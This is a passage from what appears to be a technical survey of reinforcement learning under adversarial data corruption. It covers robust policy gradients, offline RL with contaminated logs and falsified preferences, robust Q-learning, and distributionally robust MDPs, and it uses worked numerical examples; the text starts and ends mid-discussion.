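For linear MDPs, E is d and ln N is of order d², which gives a bound of √(d³H²T) + dC. In the example with C = 1,000, the two terms are about 316,000 and 10,000. The second term doesn't depend on how the adversary spreads its corruption. The bound also holds against a strong adversary if the learner knows the budget. A learner that doesn't know the budget can assume one of order √T, or use COBE against a weak adversary.

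| Algorithm | Setting | Clean term | Corruption term | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust LSVI-UCB | Linear MDP | √(d³HT) + H√T | d·C_sq,inf | Yes |
| Robust VARLin | Linear MDP | Hd^4.5·√T | Hd⁴·C | No |
| CR-LSVI-UCB | Linear MDP | √(d³H²T) | dC | Yes |
| CR-LSVI-UCB | General class | H√(E·T·ln N) | E·C | Depends on the class |

For linear functions, the weighted fit and the uncertainty have closed formulas. For a general class, the learner has to solve a nonlinear regression at every step and then search the confidence set for the function that disagrees most with the fit. The bonus also causes a statistical problem because it depends on all the past data, so the set of possible bonus functions can be very large, and ln N has to cover it. Ye and colleagues assume this set is manageable and show how to make it so in some cases, for example by computing the bonus from a small subsample.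 They do not bound the eluder dimension of neural networks.

Wei and colleagues also analysed Robust GOLF, which covers some classes that the eluder dimension doesn't. It is inefficient, and its corruption term again grows as √(CT) in the worst case.

More recent work has made progress on efficient methods for single-step problems. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) handles contextual bandits with general function classes using an ordinary regression routine. It tolerates C corrupted rounds just by exploring more. The formula for this increase suggests regret of order √(CT), so the method probably gives up the additive bound in exchange for simpler computation. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* allows heavy-tailed noise as well as corruption. For multi-step problems, *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal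 Rates* covers false rewards but leaves false transitions and function approximation to future work.

### Policy gradients when a fixed fraction of episodes is false

Every bound above becomes linear in T when an adversary controls a fixed fraction ε of the episodes. In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang and colleagues instead bound how far the final policy's value falls short of the best value. They discount rewards by a factor γ per step, so 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H. They prove that for every algorithm there is an MDP in which, with probability at least 1/4, this shortfall exceeds ε/(2(1 − γ)), even with unlimited data.

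They start from natural policy gradient, a standard method that repeats three steps:

1. Draw starting state-action pairs from an exploration distribution, run the current policy from them, and record the total reward that follows each sampled pair.
2. Fit a linear Q-function to these totals by least squares.
3. Multiply the policy's probability of each action by exp(η × estimated Q-value), and rescale.

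If false rewards stay between 0 and 1, this method is already somewhat robust. Corrupting a fraction ε of the episodes leaves a squared regression error of order ε, and the final policy's loss is of order √ε. With ε = C/T, the total loss over T episodes is of order √(CT), the same rate as Robust LSVI-UCB in the worst case. The learner doesn't need to know ε.

The exploration distribution has to cover the states that the best policy visits. The relative condition number κ measures how poorly it covers them, and the bound on the loss grows like √κ. If the best policy's states vary 100 times as much in some feature direction as the exploration data do, κ is at least 100 and the bound is at least ten times larger than at κ = 1. The bound also grows quickly with the horizon. In a tabular MDP with two actions, κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, it is below the largest possible loss only when ε is under 1 in 2,000,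 ignoring constants.

A learner without a good exploration distribution can build one from its earlier policies, using bonuses for feature directions that those policies seldom visited. The guarantee then weakens to order d²·ε^(1/7). With d = 10 features, this is below 1 only if ε is below 10⁻¹⁴, so the result has little practical value.

A single enormous false reward can ruin least squares. Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) therefore replaces the regression in step 2 with SEVER, a robust method by Diakonikolas and colleagues:

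1. Fit the regression and compute the gradient of each sample's squared error.
2. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, and score each sample by its squared deviation from the average in that direction.
3. If the average score is too high, remove the samples whose scores exceed a random threshold, and start again.

To shift the average gradient by s, an adversary with a fraction ε of the samples must move its own gradients by about s/ε, which adds about s²/ε to the variance. The filter therefore limits s to order √ε, as trimming did for rewards with finite variance. The squared regression error is then of order √ε, and the policy loss is of order ε^(1/4). Ignoring other factors, the policy loss at ε = 0.01 is 0.32, compared with a lower bound of 0.01. Zhang and colleagues leave the best possible rate open.

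The paper tests a neural version of FPG on six simulated robot control tasks, where the theorem's assumptions of a linear Q-function and finitely many actions don't hold. An adversary controlled 1 percent of the data, where it reversed the rewards and multiplied them by a factor between 1 and 64. The paper reports each algorithm's results at the factor that harmed it most, with three runs per setting. TRPO, a widely used policy gradient method, failed on every task at a factor of 64. FPG did about as well as TRPO does without an attack. On the hardest task, a humanoid robot, TRPO still learned well at factors up to 4, as the theory for bounded rewards predicts.

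At a factor of 100, TRPO taught a simulated cheetah to run backwards, because the honest 99 percent of rewards contribute 0.99 to the average and the false ones contribute −1. At a factor of 64 the average is still positive, so the failures there probably came from the added variance. Such large false rewards are also easy for a filter to find, and FPG removed a larger share of them as the factor grew. The adversary adjusted only the size of its changes and did not alter the transitions, so the experiments don't test FPG against an attack designed to get past its filter. Unlike the version in the theorem, the neural version of FPG needs an upper bound on ε.

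### Models that are least accurate for bad policies

Liu and colleagues extend their bandit result, which covers errors proportional to an action's gap, to linear MDPs with inaccurate transitions. They assume that each policy's expected total error over an episode is at most ρ times that policy's gap in value.

As in bandits, the errors the learner meets add up to about ρR at most, where R is its regret. Treating them as corruption and running CR-LSVI-UCB gives, up to logarithms,

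R ≤ √(d³H²T) + dH·ρR.

The regret therefore remains of order √(d³H²T) if ρ is below a small multiple of 1/(dH). The learner doesn't need to know ρ. It can assume a total error of √(dT), which makes the corruption term in the regret bound equal to the corruption-free term. With ten features and a million episodes, this assumed total is about 3,200. As long as the actual total stays below the assumed one, the regret is too small for the errors to push the total above it.

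This was the first result of its kind for reinforcement learning. The condition is stricter than Liu and colleagues suggest when they remark that such an MDP could be far from linear. With ten features and ten steps, 1/(dH) is 0.01. No policy's gap exceeds 1, so even the worst policy can have an expected total error of only about 0.01 per episode.

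## Learning from contaminated logged data

A hospital can't let a learning algorithm experiment on its patients, but it may have years of records showing what its doctors did and what happened next. Offline reinforcement learning searches for a good policy in such a dataset without taking any actions itself. Because the learner collects no reward during learning, the theory bounds the loss of its final policy, which is the best policy's value minus the learned policy's value. Unless stated otherwise, the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the total reward in an episode of H steps is at most H.

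An online learner can be optimistic because trying an overrated action soon reveals the mistake. An offline learner can't test actions this way, so if an action appears three times in the records and happened to go well each time, an optimistic learner would recommend it to everyone. Offline algorithms are therefore usually pessimistic, and subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each estimated value instead of adding a bonus.

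Pessimism can't replace missing data, so the guarantees also assume some coverage. Full coverage means the dataset samples every state-action pair, or every direction in feature space, reasonably often. Partial coverage requires this only for the pairs that one good policy visits.

### Spending the whole budget on the rarest pair

Zhang and colleagues prove that if an adversary can replace a fraction ε of the tuples in a dataset from a linear MDP with d features and horizon H, no learner can guarantee a loss below order dHε, however large the dataset is.

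Suppose a tabular MDP has 1,000 state-action pairs, which makes it a linear MDP with d = 1,000. The dataset has a million tuples, spread evenly, so each pair has 1,000 tuples. With ε = 0.001, the adversary can replace 1,000 tuples, which is enough to replace all the data for one pair. Spreading the data unevenly doesn't help the learner, because the rarest pair then has even fewer tuples.

To turn this into a loss, suppose that after a few steps the learner can settle in some state and repeat one action there for the remaining 16 steps. Compare two possible worlds:

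1. Action A pays 1 half the time, and everything else pays 0.
2. Action A is the same, but action B, in a different state, always pays 1. The adversary changes all of B's recorded rewards to 0.

The two datasets look the same. Repeating A earns 8 on average in both worlds, while repeating B earns 0 in the first and 16 in the second. A learner that commits to either action loses 8 in one of the worlds, and choosing by coin toss loses 4 on average in both. With a smaller ε, the adversary can still hide a pair whose mean reward is about dε, so the loss shrinks in proportion to ε.

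(The published proof attacks the rarest pair of all, which might be an action that moves the learner on and so pays only once. Considering only actions that stay in place, which make up at least half of the pairs, repairs this at the cost of a constant factor.)

If an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the logged data, no useful worst-case guarantee is possible once the dimension d reaches 1/ε, even if the adversary falsifies only rewards. The dataset serves d separate estimation problems, and the adversary can attack just one of them, which raises the contaminated fraction there from ε to dε. In ordinary robust statistics, by contrast, the error in estimating a mean need not grow with the dimension.

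Zhang and colleagues contrast this with online learning, where the best lower bound they knew was of order Hε, without the factor d. But for bandits facing a strong adversary, the KC lower bound already has a similar factor, the number of arms K. When C = εT, that bound is a loss of Kε per round.

### Robust value iteration

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, R-LSVI, works backwards from the last step like LSVI-UCB, but it uses a regression method that tolerates a fraction ε of false samples, and it subtracts a penalty instead of adding a bonus. It also splits the dataset at random into H parts, one for each step, so that the estimated next-step values are independent of the samples used in the current fit. This saves a factor of about √d.

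With full coverage, the learner needs no penalty. Let ξ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the clean data distribution, which measures how much data there is in the least explored direction. As N grows, the loss falls to order H³ε/ξ, if the noise is at most of order H. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, ξ is at most 1/d, so the bound is at best dH³ε, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of H². With ten features, ten steps and ε = 0.001, this upper bound is 10, the maximum total reward in an episode, while the lower bound is 0.1. The algorithm doesn't require ε or ξ as inputs, provided its regression method doesn't.

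Under partial coverage, the relative condition number κ again measures how well the data cover a comparison policy. In a tabular MDP, it is the largest ratio between how often that policy visits a pair and how often the pair appears in the data. The penalty is now of order

H√(dε) · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where Λ is the average of φφᵀ over the data plus a multiple of the identity matrix slightly larger than ε. If the penalty exceeds the estimation error at every pair, the algorithm never overrates its own policy. It can then lose only by underrating the comparison policy, which costs at most twice the sum of the penalties along that policy's own path. Errors elsewhere don't matter. The resulting loss is of order H²d√(κε) for large N, and the bound holds for any comparison policy with finite κ, not just the best one.

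Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on ε can be improved from √ε to linear. It can in a tabular MDP with bounded rewards. If a state-action pair makes up a share ν of the data, contamination can shift its estimate by order Hε/ν, so a penalty of that size, capped at H, is enough. The comparison policy visits that pair in at most a share κν of its steps, so the pair adds at most order κHε to the average penalty per step. Summing over SA pairs and H steps gives a loss of order H²·SA·κε. The open question therefore concerns linear features, where the corresponding penalty can become extremely large in poorly covered directions.

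### Why the learner must know ε

Under partial coverage, the penalty in R-LSVI depends on ε, so the algorithm must know ε in advance. Zhang and colleagues use a two-armed bandit to prove that, in general, no learner can avoid this requirement.

A dataset has a million records. Arm 1 appears in 1,000 of them and paid 1 every time. Arm 2 appears in the other 999,000 and paid 1 half the time. There are two explanations:

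1. The data are honest, and arm 1 always pays 1.
2. The adversary has ε = 0.001. Arm 1 always pays 0, and the adversary rewrote all of its records.

A learner whose loss approaches zero on every clean dataset as the data grow has to choose arm 1 here, because the first explanation might be true. It then loses 1/2 if the second is true. The same construction works for every ε up to 1/2. The theorem gives a failure probability of at least 1/4, because arm 1 may appear in a random dataset slightly more often than the adversary's budget allows.

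A learner that knows ε = 0.001 can't tell the two explanations apart either, but it can choose arm 2. It then loses 1/2 if the data are uncorrupted. That loss is within its guarantee, because κ is 1,000 for the policy that plays arm 1, so κε is 1. For the policy that plays arm 2, κ is about 1, and the learner does as well as that policy under both explanations. A learner that knows ε can work out how rare an action must be before it should ignore the action's good results.

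With two arms, an online learner can limit the effect of false rewards by pulling both arms equally often. False rewards in a fraction ε of the rounds then shift either arm's average by at most about 2ε, whatever ε is. Similarly, the policy gradient method for contaminated episodes reaches a loss of order √(κε) without knowing ε, given a good exploration distribution.

Equal exploration provides this advantage but increases regret. A low-regret learner rarely pulls arms that look bad, so its data cover them as poorly as this dataset covers arm 1. The attack with a budget of twice the clean regret exploits this poor coverage.

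### Weighting a whole dataset at once

Ye again uses a total budget C, which sums the adversary's changes to the Bellman operator over the state-action pairs the data collector visited. The data are T logged episodes, each with total reward at most 1. The adversary acts during collection, so one false transition changes the rest of that episode.

The method, CR-PEVI, uses the same uncertainty weights as the online algorithms, min{1, α/u}. Online, the learner can set them one sample at a time, but in a fixed dataset every sample's uncertainty depends on all the weights, and the weights depend on the uncertainties. CR-PEVI solves this by iteration:

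1. Start with every weight equal to 1.
2. Compute each sample's uncertainty using the current weights.
3. Compute new weights from these uncertainties.
4. Repeat until no weight changes by more than a factor of 2.

Lower weights raise the uncertainties, which lowers the weights further. Because the weights can only fall and can't go below a positive limit, the process converges. Suppose a pair appears 100 times, shares no features with other pairs, and α is 0.032. With λ = 1, the weight of each of its samples goes from 1 to 0.32 to 0.18. Continuing would bring it to about 0.11, but the process stops at 0.18 because the proof only needs the weights to be within a factor of 2 of what the final uncertainties require.

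CR-PEVI then runs value iteration with weighted least squares, subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty at each pair. In a linear MDP, its loss is of order

Hd^(3/2)/√T + dC/T.

These are the regret terms of CR-LSVI-UCB divided by T. In the earlier example with ten features and C = 1,000, they are about 0.32 and 0.01. Ye adapts the rarest-pair construction to show that a loss of order dC/T is unavoidable even if the learner knows C. CR-PEVI needs C to set α, but assuming a budget of about √T works here as it does online. In experiments with neural networks, Ye tunes α instead.

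The dC/T term depends on a stronger condition than the partial coverage under which the paper presents its result. For any two functions in the class, the average squared difference over the data must be at least a constant c times the largest squared difference at any state-action pair. In linear MDPs, this is full coverage, with c at most of order 1/d. Without this condition, the bound contains a coverage coefficient that depends on the weights.

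This condition seems to make the weights unnecessary. Let e be the largest error of an ordinary, unweighted fit at step h, let C_h be the corruption at that step, and let L be the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate the class. The condition makes the summed squared error at least cTe². Noise and corruption allow it to be at most of order L + e·C_h. Solving for e gives

e ≤ order √(L/(cT)) + C_h/(cT),

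and summing over the steps gives the same bound as CR-PEVI, without the weights and without knowing C. Any theoretical advantage of weighting must therefore come from datasets with partial coverage, for which there is no comparably simple bound.

### Q-learning with false rewards

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(x, a) for every state x and action a. After observing a reward r and a next state x′, it moves Q(x, a) a small step towards r + γ·max Q(x′, a′), where γ is the discount factor. It can learn from data generated by another policy, called the behavior policy.

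Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, show that if an adversary corrupts each reward with probability ε, Q-learning converges to the exact solution of a different MDP, whose mean rewards include the corrupted ones. In one state of their example, action L has reward 1 and action R has reward −1, and the two are otherwise equally good. With ε = 0.01, the adversary can replace L's reward with −299 and R's with 299. The average rewards become −2 and 2, so the algorithm learns to prefer R, and its Q-values are off by 3. Larger corrupted rewards can make the errors arbitrarily large.

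The robust version changes only the reward in the update:

1. Store every reward observed at each pair.
2. At each update, compute a trimmed mean of that pair's stored rewards.
3. If the trimmed mean lies outside a plausible range, cap it.
4. Use the result in place of the latest reward.

The third step imposes a cap because a trimmed mean is accurate only with high probability. Without the cap, one rare failure could make the Q-values arbitrarily large in magnitude, and the convergence proof requires them to stay bounded.

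The 2024 algorithm draws a sample for every pair in every round, which requires a simulator. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, by the same two authors, covers data from a behavior policy that visits one pair at a time. This version replaces implausible estimates with zero. After T samples, the largest error in any Q-value is, up to logarithms, of order

σ/(λ^(3/2)(1 − γ)^(5/2)√T) + σ√ε/(λ(1 − γ)),

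where λ is the frequency of the least visited pair and σ bounds the size of the mean rewards and their standard deviations. A variant that doesn't know σ achieves nearly the same bound by letting the plausible range widen slowly over time.

The paper also proves that an error of order σ√ε/(1 − γ) is unavoidable. Suppose ε is 0.01 and a reward is usually 0 but equals 10 about once in a hundred visits. The 10s may all be false, in which case the true mean is 0. They may also be nearly all genuine, since a reward with this distribution has a standard deviation σ of about 1, and in that case the mean is 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the value of repeating the action forever differs by 10 between the two cases.

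The bounds still differ by a factor of 1/λ, which is probably an artefact of the proof. The paper's explanation is that the least visited state-action pair is easy to poison, but in its model each reward is false with probability ε at every pair, so the adversary can't concentrate on one. Once every pair has enough data, all the estimated rewards are accurate to order σ√ε, and these errors shift the optimal Q-values by at most order σ√ε/(1 − γ).

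The √ε rate also depends on rewards that can be very large. When rewards lie in a known bounded range, clipping each one to that range limits the bias to order ε, as in best-arm identification. The main theorem of the 2024 paper assumes such rewards, yet Maity and Mitra conjecture that its √ε term is unavoidable. If honest rewards have no noise, the median of each pair's rewards equals the true value once most samples are honest.

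### More features than samples

The bounds for linear MDPs are useless if the number of features d exceeds the number of samples. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) assume that only s of the features affect rewards and transitions, though the learner doesn't know which. The adversary can replace a fraction ε of the trajectories.

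With full coverage, value iteration with a sparse robust regression has a loss of order H³s√ε/ξ and runs in polynomial time. Under partial coverage, the usual uncertainty penalty can grow with d rather than s. Suppose all state-action pairs share one constant feature, each pair also has a feature of its own, and the pairs are equally common in the data. For any fixed set of 2s features, the squared uncertainty averages 2s over the pairs. But the right set is unknown, so the penalty at each pair must cover the worst set for that pair. That set includes the pair's own feature, which raises the squared uncertainty to about d. (The example in the paper shows only a factor of two.) The standard analysis therefore fails, though this doesn't rule out every form of value iteration.

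Value iteration needs such a penalty because it chooses its policy after estimating the values, and so favours state-action pairs whose values it has overestimated. Tran and colleagues use an actor-critic method, which fixes a policy before estimating its value. The critic has to be pessimistic only about the current policy's starting value, so it finds the lowest one consistent with the data. The actor then shifts probability towards actions that have high value estimates from the critic.

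This gives a loss bound of order H³√(κsε), where κ is now computed over only those directions that involve at most 2s features. With five relevant features, ten steps and κ = 1, the bound is below the largest possible loss only if ε is under 1 in 50,000, ignoring constants. The bound also relies on a regression that no known method can compute efficiently. A faster regression raises the bound to order H³√(κs)·ε^(1/4), and even then there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for the critic's optimization.

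### Falsified preferences

Some datasets record people's choices between pairs of trajectories instead of rewards. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* assumes that the probability of preferring one trajectory is a logistic function of the difference in total reward. An adversary may falsify a fraction ε of the comparisons, altering the trajectories as well as the choices.

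The method first rescales and filters the trajectories' features, since the adversary may have planted extreme trajectories. It then estimates the reward function by trimmed maximum likelihood, alternating between fitting the rewards and setting aside the fraction ε of comparisons that fit worst. With full coverage, it passes the estimated rewards to R-LSVI. The coverage condition now applies to differences between the two trajectories in a pair, because a person's preference between two similar trajectories provides little information about the rewards.

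With full coverage, the loss is of order ε^(1−o(1)), or roughly ε·exp(√(ln(1/ε))). The hidden constants are large. If a trajectory's feature vector can be as long as √H, the bound for H = 10 steps includes a factor of about exp(2√10) ≈ 560. This factor arises because the logistic curve is nearly flat when one trajectory is much better than the other, so the labels then contain little information about how much better it is.

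Under partial coverage, the estimated rewards may be far from the true ones. The method keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best one, then looks for the one under which the best policy has the smallest advantage over a reference policy. It needs the reference policy because adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward doesn't change any preferences.

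This search requires the slope of the optimal value with respect to the rewards, but R-LSVI returns only the value, with an error of order √ε. Estimating the slope from the values at two sets of rewards a distance m apart divides that error by m and adds another of order m. The best choice of m gives a total error of order ε^(1/4). The theorem also requires about H^(3/2)·d⁵/ε³ comparisons, which is 3 trillion for ten features, ten steps and ε = 0.01.

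A second method finds the slope without differencing. In a linear MDP, the slope is the vector of average features that the best policy visits, so the method uses an algorithm that returns these averages along with its policy. The loss is then of order √ε, under a different partial coverage condition.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to n agents, each with its own preferences. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone, and the loss is the sum of what each agent could gain by such a change. With full coverage, the loss is of order n·ε^(1−o(1)). If the data cover only an equilibrium and all single-agent deviations from it, the loss is of order n√ε.

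Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, so Nika and colleagues also consider coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, the agents may coordinate through shared random signals, and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore them. Their algorithm for this weaker goal has a loss of the same order, n√ε, and runs in quasi-polynomial time.

The table evaluates the dependence on ε alone for large datasets, leaving out all other factors.

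| Data | Coverage | Rate | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged tuples | Full | ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Logged tuples | Partial | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Sparse features | Full | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Sparse features, faster regression | Partial | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Preferences | Full | ε^(1−o(1)) | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Preferences, values only | Partial | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Preferences, with average features | Partial | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |

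At 1 percent contamination, the nearly linear rate for preferences is hardly better than √ε. It becomes substantially better only when false comparisons are much rarer.

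## How distributionally robust decision processes differ from corruption models

The guarantees so far compare the learner with the best policy for the uncorrupted MDP, so they offer no protection if that MDP changes after training. For example, a hospital's records may be accurate, but next year's patients may respond differently to treatment. In a distributionally robust MDP, the learner usually has clean training data and looks for a policy that still does well when the transitions change.

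### Planning for the worst transitions

Nilim and El Ghaoui (*Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, 2005) warn that an MDP's best policy can be very sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities. They and Iyengar (*Robust dynamic programming*, 2002; journal version 2005) therefore give each state-action pair an uncertainty set U(x, a) instead of a single next-state distribution. The set usually surrounds a nominal distribution p₀, which may come from past data or a simulator.

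A policy's robust value is its expected total reward under the worst transitions in these sets. The goal is the policy with the highest robust value, which the planner finds from the robust Bellman equation:

Q_h(x, a) = r_h(x, a) + min_{p in U_h(x, a)} Σ_x′ p(x′) · max_a′ Q_{h+1}(x′, a′).

The only change from the ordinary equation is the minimum over p. The planner still works backwards from the last step, but solves one small minimization per state-action pair. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) reports that this requires practically no extra computation for sets defined by KL divergence.

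The equation relies on rectangularity, which means the adversary's choice of distribution at one state-action pair doesn't limit its choices anywhere else. Iyengar's proof uses this to split the minimum over all future transitions into one for the current step and one for the later steps. Without rectangularity, the worst choice now might rule out the worst choice later, so the planner couldn't treat the steps separately.

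Rectangularity can make the plan too cautious. Suppose a drone flies out and back in a steady wind of unknown direction, completing a leg with probability 0.9 in a tailwind and 0.7 in a headwind. It has a tailwind on one leg and a headwind on the other, so it completes the round trip with probability 0.63. Rectangular sets let the adversary reverse the wind halfway, so the drone can face a headwind on both legs and the robust value is only 0.49. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that such linked uncertainties often arise in practice. But *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that robust planning is strongly NP-hard for general sets, even convex ones.

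A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets the uncertainties of different actions in the same state depend on each other. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément and Si, 2024) describes it as still compatible with dynamic programming. This dependence can change the best policy, as an example in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows. One action leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one, and the other action reverses these probabilities. If p is completely unknown but the same for both actions, a learner that picks an action by tossing a coin reaches the good state half the time. If the adversary can set each action's probabilities separately, it can make both lead to the bad state.

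Rectangularity also lets the adversary choose a new distribution each time the learner returns to the same state-action pair. Iyengar proves that this makes no difference to a policy that always acts the same way in a given state. But if the transitions are fixed and unknown, a policy that uses its history may do better because it can learn during deployment.

### Common uncertainty sets

The table gives the worst-case value of an action when the set has radius ω = 0.1 and the next state is either a good one worth 1 or a bad one worth 0. In the nominal MDP, the bad state has probability 0.1 in the third column and 0 in the fourth.

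| Set | Condition on p | Bad state at 0.1 | Bad state at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (TV) | ½ Σ \|p − p₀\| ≤ ω | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chi-squared | Σ (p − p₀)²/p₀ ≤ ω | 0.81 | 1 |
| KL divergence | Σ p log(p/p₀) ≤ ω | 0.74 | 1 |
| R-contamination | p = (1 − ω)p₀ + ωq, for any q | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The radius is measured differently for each set, so the third column can't be used to rank them. More importantly, TV and R-contamination sets allow transitions to states that the nominal MDP never reaches, while chi-squared and KL sets only reweight the next states that already occur (last column).

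The planner doesn't have to search over all distributions. For a KL set, the worst-case expectation of a next-state value V is

max_{η>0} { −η log E₀[exp(−V/η)] − ηω },

where E₀ is the average under p₀, so a search over the single number η is enough.

Iyengar sets the KL radius from data, using an approximate confidence region for the true transitions. With three possible next states and n = 100 samples, the radius for 95 percent confidence is about 0.03. The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n even if some samples are corrupted, so it has the same weakness as the confidence radius in arm elimination.

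### Before or after the decision

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish the two kinds of robustness by timing. If the distribution may shift after the decision, the decision-maker minimizes the largest loss over all distributions near the data. If contamination came before the decision, a statistician can try to undo it, and minimizes the smallest loss over nearby distributions. Trimmed maximum likelihood does this when it sets aside the human preferences that fit worst. A learner preparing for a shift would tend to give those same preferences more weight. (Offline corruption-robust methods are pessimistic too, but only because their data may cover the original MDP poorly.)

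The word "contamination" can be misleading because both fields use the same mixture formula. Suppose 90 percent of an action's recorded transitions lead to a state worth 1 and the rest to a state worth 0:

- In *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training samples come from the nominal MDP, and contamination affects the transitions after deployment. At a level of 0.1, the action's robust value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
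- In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, the contamination is in the training samples. If a tenth of them may be false, the action's true value lies between 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 and 1.

According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that withstand outliers. That use is closer to corruption models than to distributionally robust decision processes.

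| | Distributionally robust MDP | Corruption model |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the disturbance | Deployment | Training |
| Training data | Clean samples from the nominal MDP | Partly false |
| Limit on the adversary | Radius ω at each state-action pair | Total C or fraction ε |
| Benchmark | Policy with the best worst-case value | Best policy for the uncorrupted MDP |
| Price | Less reward if nothing changes | Extra regret or a worse final policy |

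Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, call distributional robustness and corruption robustness fundamentally different problems that are not directly comparable. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library and benchmark, still includes methods that downweight corrupted samples in the same taxonomy as methods for deployment shifts.

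### Two failures in one small MDP

A robot can reach its goal by a ledge or a detour. The ledge takes ten steps and gives a reward of 1 at the end, while the detour takes one step and gives 0.8. A fall ends the episode with a reward of 0. In the nominal MDP the robot never falls, so the ledge is the better route.

With a TV shift of radius 0.1, each step may cause a fall with probability up to 0.1. The robust Bellman equation gives a value of 0.9 for the last step of the ledge, 0.81 for the last two, and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 for the whole route. The detour's robust value is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

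A corruption-robust learner such as COBE has regret of order √T + C, so it learns to take the ledge in nearly every episode if C is small compared with T. If the ground becomes slippery after training, its average reward falls to 0.35, less than half of what the detour would earn. Its regret guarantee still holds because it covers only the nominal MDP.

A robust planner with clean data takes the detour. If the ground never becomes slippery, it loses 0.2 per episode, or 200,000 over a million episodes. This loss is linear in T, whereas an additive corruption bound counts each unit of corruption once. In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) try to improve this trade-off by adjusting the radius during training according to the agent's progress. In their experiments, average returns under perturbations were 24.1 percent higher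 than with fixed or heuristic schedules.

Poisoned data can defeat the robust planner as well. Suppose it has 1,000 records for each of the 11 state-action pairs, and an adversary rewrites 900 of the detour's records as falls. That is about 8 percent of the dataset. The detour now seems to succeed only 10 percent of the time, and its estimated robust value is 0. The planner therefore chooses the ledge and earns 0.35 after the shift, instead of 0.72. (At this radius, 465 false records would have been enough.)

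A larger radius doesn't help. At ω = 0.9, the set around the false estimate includes the detour's true transitions, but the planner evaluates the detour under the worst distribution in the set, which still gives it a value of 0. The ledge's value is tiny but positive, so the planner chooses the ledge.

The same attack does not harm a learner that is trained to find the nominal optimum, because the ledge was already the best route in the nominal MDP. A bound on the nominal loss from contaminated data therefore does not show how well the policy will withstand a shift.

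### How much data a robust policy needs

*Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers a learner with a simulator that can sample any state-action pair. To get within τ of the best value, ordinary learning needs on the order of SAH⁴/τ² samples, where S and A are again the numbers of states and actions and H is the number of steps. The paper's bound for learning a robust policy under TV is SAH⁵/τ², which is larger by a factor of H.

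But robustness doesn't always require more data. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2023) shows that robust learning under TV always takes fewer samples in the worst case than ordinary learning, while under chi-squared it can take far more. TV helps partly because the adversary can send the learner to the worst state with probability ω at every step. With rewards between 0 and 1, the robust values of any two states then differ by at most 1/ω, however long the horizon, so the learner has less to find out about the distant future.

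Bounds for KL sets can be much worse. The 2023 bound for KL sets has an additional factor exponential in H, and *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) lists an earlier bound that is exponential in 1/(1 − γ), the discounted counterpart of H.

Without a simulator, learning a robust policy can be impossible. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) gives an example with a good state and a bad state. In the nominal MDP, the learner starts in the good state and always stays there, so it never learns how to act in the bad one. But the worst transitions in a total-variation uncertainty set lead to the bad state. Robust regret, which adds up the shortfall in robust value over all episodes, is therefore at least of order ωT for every algorithm. A simulator avoids this problem because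 the learner can sample the bad state directly. Some earlier online methods instead assumed fail states, like the robot's fall, after which no decisions remain.

Ghosh and colleagues avoid this obstacle by using chi-squared and KL sets. A rough calculation shows how these sets differ. Suppose the nominal MDP leads to a bad state with small probability q. In T episodes the learner sees that state about qT times, so its estimate of the state's value has an error of about 1/√(qT). How much this matters depends on how far the adversary can raise q:

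- Under chi-squared, it can raise q to about √(ωq). The resulting error in the robust value is about √(ω/T), which doesn't depend on q.
- Under KL, it can raise q to about ω/log(1/q), so the error grows almost like 1/√q as the state becomes rarer.
- Under TV, it can raise q to about ω even if q is zero and the learner has no data at all.

The results of Ghosh and colleagues follow this pattern. Their algorithm adds exploration bonuses to estimates of the robust value, and under chi-squared it needs order H⁵(1 + ω)SA/τ² samples, which matches their lower bound up to logarithms. Under KL it needs order

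H⁵ · exp(2H²) · SA/(p_min·τ²),

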